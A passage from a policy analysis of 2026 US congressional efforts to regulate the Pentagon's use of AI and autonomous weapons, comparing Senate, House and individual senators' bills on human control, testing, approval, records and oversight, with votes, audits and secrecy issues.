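The government broadly agreed with the Commons committee, and its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 went further in the same direction. Its plans included a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, with more than £1 billion of funding and delivery due in 2027. The ministry probably wanted such a network anyway, so the committee's influence is hard to judge. The government was more willing to accept advice to move faster than advice that would have limited its choices, such as the Lords' definition.

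### What Congress had already put into law

Until 2026, Congress mostly used its power over the Pentagon's AI to get information. The 2024 NDAA requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. The 2025 NDAA requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also states as policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action.

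These provisions allow the committees to object to a change or a weapon but do not stop the department from going ahead. The committees would receive notice of a looser directive after it had taken effect.

The 2026 act added the duty to assess major AI systems and set up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. The committee must study how advanced AI may develop and report to Congress by the beginning of 2027, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget. The Institute for Law & AI warns that its busy members may be tempted to pass the work to less powerful subordinates, who could write an acceptable report and leave the difficult disagreements for later.

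### The Senate committee's text on human control

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in June 2026, when it approved its draft of the 2027 NDAA. Arms Control Today reports that autonomous weapons and military AI would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and adds some content to it by requiring that:

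- people can supervise a system, intervene and stop it;
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control;
- the people in control receive adequate monitoring data;
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- it operates in line with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The draft would also write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law and specify how to test them. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, has just lost most of its staff and would take on the new task of ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries".

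The draft bans the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but it does not ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets. A president could therefore make the launch decision, as the draft requires, using a list of targets that a model had produced in a few minutes.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would bar the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. According to Arms Control Today, the draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

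Most of the text comes from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June, two days before the committee finished its work. Substantial parts come from Senator Mark Kelly's bill. The Republican majority accepted the text into the base draft, so its supporters did not have to win a separate vote.

That agreement probably depended on the text's other half, which urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. FastDemocracy's *S 4707* (2026) lists a bill from the same day, evidently the Reed-Coons one, whose title puts the policy of "maximizing autonomy" before the requirements for review. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the draft likewise includes both the review of autonomous weapons and a department-wide system for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed".

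The Pentagon can currently change its directive by itself, and President Trump ordered it to do so in June. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's provision would effectively override that order by preventing the removal of people from decisions to attack. Putting the review into law would also stop Hegseth's team for removing barriers from waiving it, though the department could still loosen anything the law did not mention.

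### What Kelly's qualifiers allow

In the U.S. Senate text of Kelly's bill, the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The bill doesn't specify who decides what is practicable, so the department would decide. A programme manager might argue that a radio link for supervision is impracticable because the enemy will jam it, or because it would make a small drone too heavy. American laws often contain this phrase, for the sensible reason that Congress cannot foresee every design and might otherwise ban a useful weapon by accident.

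The qualifier "when appropriate given system design" further limits three of the requirements: to allow supervision, to let people stop an attack, and to provide manual control when the enemy jams or deceives the system. The Army could therefore use its own design choices to avoid requirements that are supposed to shape the design. For example, if it designed a loitering munition without a radio receiver, nobody could call the munition back, and the Army could answer that a stop control was not appropriate for that design.

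The same words appear in the bill's definition of "ultimate human responsibility", so the main principle has the same gap. Congress could close most of that gap by requiring a written explanation for each missing control, with approval from someone outside the programme.

The duty to keep records is harder to avoid because it has only the first qualifier. That qualifier also applies to the duty to operate in line with the law, which is odd, because nobody is excused from the law of armed conflict when compliance is impracticable. It is unclear how many of these qualifiers the Senate committee kept in its own draft.

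Kelly's bill would also require DOT&E to certify some autonomous weapons before fielding, after an independent red team had tried jamming and deceiving them. The requirement covers only weapons that can select and engage targets "without human supervision". The Army could add an abort button to its munition and argue that it no longer needed a certificate, even if jamming would disable the button where the Army meant to use the munition. Unlike the current directive, the bill has no waiver for urgent military need, so programmes facing a long queue at DOT&E would have a strong reason to add such a button.

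Another provision would require DOT&E to publish testing standards on a public website within 18 months, including benchmarks for reliability and for how well people and machines perform together. These would be very useful to outsiders. The existing test manual has no numerical pass marks. Operators would also take regular tests in identifying targets without AI, so that they could still do it when the AI failed.

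### House section 1513

Section 1513 of the House draft would instead direct the Pentagon to update its own policies, including Directive 3000.09. According to the House Armed Services Committee's summary of the May text, the updated policies would have to cover approval, testing, human involvement, auditability and rapid retesting. They would apply to autonomous weapons and to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force.

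This would cover software that the directive leaves out, such as a tool that ranks 50 buildings for attack. Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon used many such systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran. He says planners now ask AI to work out which targets to attack, which weapons to use and how to carry out the attack.

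However, the House would leave the content of the rules to the Pentagon. The department could arguably comply with a policy that requires one officer to approve each recommendation but sets no minimum time for doing so. Negotiators could combine the strengths of the two texts by applying the Senate's requirements on records and intervention to the House's wider range of software.

### Gillibrand's approval rules

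The June U.S. Senate text of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill bases its rules on the harm a system could do. It designates several uses of AI as "high-consequence", including support for lethal targeting, cyber operations outside the department's networks, and autonomous weapons. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the joint chiefs or someone more senior would have to approve each in writing before it went into operational use.

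Before approving the ranking tool, that official would have to ensure that the department had tested it realistically, documented its known limits and set up logging and continuous monitoring. These checks apply "as appropriate to the application", so the official could decide that some were unnecessary. Even so, a senior official would have to sign off on a tool that currently needs no senior approval.

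The department would also have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment of a "category" of application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The committees might therefore be told about the first tool that recommends targets but not about later ones.

Gillibrand's bill is strictest on autonomous weapons and would ban most of them. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships, but not those that defend uncrewed ships. The directive currently exempts weapons defending uncrewed ships from senior review. Under the bill, a gun like the Phalanx could automatically protect a destroyer but not a drone ship beside it.

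To get any other autonomous weapon, the defence secretary would have to ask Congress to pass a joint resolution naming that weapon and its mission. The Senate could debate the resolution for no more than 10 hours, and any approval would expire after three years. This would give elected representatives real control, but few of them have the time or expertise to judge test results for individual munitions.

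Exempt weapons would require a certificate to be sent to Congress 30 days before fielding. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which include ordinary "fire and forget" missiles, so the committees could receive many certificates for familiar weapons and overlook one for an unusual weapon. The bill also contains a contradiction that needs correcting, because it lists the selection of nuclear targets among the uses that a senior official can approve but bans it three sections later.

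### Schiff's HALO Act

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), would write the directive's two senior reviews into law and tighten them. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon if its makers do not intend it to act autonomously in any mode, but the bill would exempt it only if it were incapable of doing so. A munition with dormant target-selection software would therefore need review. The bill would also require review of a normally exempt defensive weapon if its engagement zone included a densely populated area.

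The HALO Act would require testing "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so the military services could not avoid operational tests by using the fast route for prototypes. It would also hold weapons to the Pentagon's ethical principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, and require the department to publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect.

However, one of its best ideas is optional. Tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation. Changing "may" to "shall" would require the services to measure human control, which they could otherwise assume.

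Under another safeguard, an uncrewed weapon that lost its communications link could not select and attack targets that an operator had not already selected. This would probably rule out the munition that hunts for any tank in a jammed area. But the clause also mentions "specific types of targets", so the Army might argue that the operator had already selected the type.

The bill's provisions on weapons already in service are contradictory. The department would have up to 360 days after enactment to review these weapons, and would then have to "immediately cease all use" of any that did not comply. Yet it would also have to send Congress any justification it had for continuing to use those same weapons, so a commander would not know whether to stop using them.

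The exemptions are also wide. Most of the bill, apart from the testing rules, would exempt systems that are not weapon systems and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. One exemption, for urgent defence where nobody is likely to be hurt, covers "unmanned aircraft systems". This wording could exempt drones themselves, though Schiff presumably meant defence against them.

| Proposal | What would need approval | Who would approve it | Main way to avoid it |
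|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's draft | Autonomous weapons, under the existing review | Senior officials, with testing by DOT&E | Argue that the level of human judgement is already "appropriate" |
| House section 1513 | Weapons and software that influences the use of force | Whoever the Pentagon's new policy names | Write an undemanding policy |
| Kelly | Autonomous weapons that work without supervision | DOT&E | Add a supervising operator |
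| Gillibrand | Autonomous weapons, targeting support and other high-consequence uses | An under secretary, the vice chairman or someone more senior | Treat a new tool as part of a category that Congress already knows about |
| Schiff | Autonomous weapons, and semi-autonomous ones that could act autonomously | Three senior officials, twice | Describe the software as "not a weapon system" |

### A school in Iran

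One attack shows how differently these proposals would work. On the first day of the American campaign in Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer. Some suspected that Anthropic's model Claude had played a part. The technology scholar Kevin Baker put much more of the blame on the Maven Smart System and the officials behind it. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, and Baker argued that nobody had updated the database to reflect the change.

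If Baker is right, a stop button would not have saved the school, because nobody knew of a reason to press it. The Senate committee's requirement for records would have helped investigators afterwards. Kelly's certification would not have applied, since it covers only weapons that work without supervision.

Gillibrand's bill would have required an official to approve a new system of this kind before its first use. That official would have had a reason to ask how old the target information could be, although the bill does not specifically require that question. It also does not clearly require approval for systems already in operation.

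Schiff's bill comes closest to addressing the failure Baker describes. It would require a system to give operators timely feedback on the "quality and sufficiency" of its data, which could include a warning that an entry was ten years old. But the Pentagon could argue that a headquarters targeting system is not a weapon system and so is exempt. The House text would cover the software but leave any rule on the age of data to the Pentagon. Combining Schiff's requirement with the House's coverage would address that failure.

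### The sponsors' reasons

Gillibrand said in a statement that the Pentagon was moving towards using extremely powerful AI without sensible safeguards, and that she wanted clear rules that didn't stifle progress (NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). Schiff said the previous few months had shown an urgent need for guardrails. Gizmodo, which reported his comment, linked the Democrats' bills to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

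The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office argues that people must keep control of some military decisions, whatever the merits of AI, because those decisions are too consequential for machines. Her bill would ban three uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons. Unlike an argument based on error rates, this one would still hold if a model became more accurate than any officer.

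Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that Congress was also responding to a legal concern, that civilians might be killed with no human decision-maker clearly responsible. Schiff's bill would address this by making a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. But it defines that person as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, who could be a general with no practical chance to judge any single attack.

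The bills from five senators were among the first serious attempts in Congress to put safeguards on military AI, according to Just Security. In the House, Representative Don Beyer proposed the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in July, which would make weapons and AI-enabled systems subject to "appropriate levels of human command responsibility".

### Objections from both sides

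The Pentagon mainly objects that restrictions cause delays and reduce flexibility. A senior defence official told Reuters, in remarks relayed by the American radio station WCBM, that overly strict limits in AI contracts could "threaten military missions", and that the department needed flexible access to AI to keep up with China, Russia and the changing use of drones. The official was discussing contracts, not these bills, but the same argument applies to a law that delays a new weapon.

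The argument applies most strongly to Gillibrand's ban. Jamming is one of the best reasons for giving a weapon autonomy, and an army that needed a joint resolution for each such weapon could lose months while an enemy adapted in weeks. The argument is weaker against requirements for records and realistic tests. Keeping a log does not slow a munition's attack, and engineers need the same data to fix its faults.

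Suppliers have a related complaint about vague definitions, which the law firm Wiley raised about the House's incident-reporting programme. The complaint would also apply to Kelly's bill, which does not define "artificial intelligence capability". A company that sells the Army a scheduling assistant could reasonably ask whether the product needs a fail-safe for manual control.

ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged both armed services committees to guarantee that members of the armed forces have the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons. It cited Vice President J.D. Vance's calls to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. According to ARI, the letter's signatories wanted, at a minimum, an operator to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

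That standard is better than "appropriate levels of human judgment" because testers could measure it by planting errors. But it would forbid some weapons that the Senate draft allows, including some defences against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. An exception for such defences, like the one in Gillibrand's bill, would solve most of that problem.

ARI's director, Eric Gastfriend, said the House draft needed both more talent and resources to speed up useful AI and more safeguards for high-risk uses (ARI). In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust guardrails in the final act.

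### The votes and the position in December 2026

| Date in 2026 | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | House Armed Services Committee approves its bill | 44–12 |
| June | Senate Armed Services Committee approves its bill | 18–9 |
| 14 July | Senate votes on whether to begin debate | 50–46, short of the 60 needed |
| 22 July | House passes its bill | 216–212 |

The totals are from Greenberg Traurig. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives the same House vote total, but MeriTalk gives 219–206. MeriTalk lists six Democrats who voted for the House bill and seven Republicans who voted against it.

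These votes were on the whole defence budget, so they reveal little about support for AI rules. All 12 opponents in the House committee were Democrats, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Kelly voted against the Senate bill, which contained his own provision, because of the bill's cost and what he called a lack of transparency. Senate Democrats then blocked debate on a bill even though their own leaders had largely written its text on human control. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the war with Iran and the level of spending.

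As a result, the full Senate had not voted on the human-control text when negotiations over the final act began. Committee staff worked out a compromise in private. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that in November Senator Tim Kaine expected the defence policy act and the defence spending bill to be settled at the same time. The AI provisions therefore also depended on resolving a dispute over spending.

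On 3 December, negotiators were close to finishing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that people familiar with the talks expected the package within days and expected it to include three measures on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It does not mention the rules on human control. No final text had appeared by 4 December, so it was still unknown whether the Senate provisions, House section 1513 or a mixture of the two had survived.

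Both chambers must pass the same text before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or the bills expire. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century, so some act is likely. The sponsors of the AI provisions will have more power in the next Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee. If this year's act omits the provisions, he could put the same text into the next year's bill, which would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

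The Senate draft would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, but in early December support for including it in the final act looked weak. Without waiting for Congress, the Pentagon published a schedule for establishing its own Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 (Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*).

### Hearings, money and audits

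Committees can also put pressure on the Pentagon without passing a new law, most simply by questioning officials in public. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials, scrutiny of contracts with private companies and a revived subcommittee on oversight and investigations, according to Greenberg Traurig. In a useful hearing on AI, members would ask for specific figures, such as how long officers spent on each recommended target in Iran and how many they rejected.

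Restricting spending gives Congress more leverage, because the Pentagon cannot legally spend money on what Congress has prohibited. The Senate draft already does this elsewhere. It would prohibit spending on removing the Army's stored equipment from Europe, and would bar troop cuts in South Korea until the defence secretary certified that they were in the national interest. The committee's summary lists no similar condition for AI. Congress could, for example, withhold part of a targeting programme's budget until testers had measured how many errors its users catch.

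Funding can also restrict the Pentagon by accident. Congress had not passed a spending bill for 2027, so the department was operating under a temporary law that generally barred new programmes until 11 December. The limit applied to new projects regardless of how well they had been tested, while existing ones could continue.

GAO gives committees months of work by auditors who can read documents and interview staff, which hearings rarely provide. In June 2023 it recommended that the Defense Department and the Army, Navy and Air Force write guidance on buying AI, and the department agreed. But GAO cannot enforce its recommendations. In later audits, it still found teams without monitoring plans and agencies that did not collect lessons from AI purchases.

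Committees could get more from these audits by turning an ignored recommendation into a legal duty with a deadline. They can also choose what GAO examines next. The Senate draft would have GAO study the Pentagon's use of non-disclosure agreements and its protection of whistleblowers, which both affect whether staff will tell Congress about a faulty system.

### Secrecy and the missing inventory

Secrecy limits all of these methods. Kelly's bill would give the defence committees classified briefings on incidents, and Gillibrand's would put the justification for each new autonomous weapon in a classified annex. Members could learn a lot that they could not repeat in public, which makes it hard to build support for change. The Senate committee also met in closed sessions to write its own rules on human control. In Britain, the Defence Committee has no automatic right to see classified papers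 and depends on what ministers agree to share.

Suppliers may also become more cautious about answering Congress. Under an executive order issued in November, companies with federal contracts must inform the White House when Congress asks them about those contracts, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*. Even if the order doesn't forbid companies to answer, an engineer who knows of a fault in a targeting model may be less willing to speak to a committee if the company must report the conversation to its customer's political leaders.

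The public also lacks a basic list of the AI the Pentagon uses. Most federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, but government-wide rules exempt the Department of Defense. The exemption covers the whole department, so it applies to software that schedules repairs or a chatbot in a military hospital as well as to software that finds targets.

Even the internal counts are hard to interpret. GAO reported in 2022 that the department had listed at least 685 AI projects, excluding classified ones. The figure in GAO's October 2026 audit was a little over 300. The department may have cancelled projects, merged them or counted them differently. Unless a committee knows which, it can't tell what share of the projects has been tested.

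Congress could narrow the exemption without exposing secrets. The department could publish its unclassified uses of AI in offices, hospitals and workshops, and give the defence committees a classified list of the rest. That list would include the name of the official who approved each system and the date of its last test.
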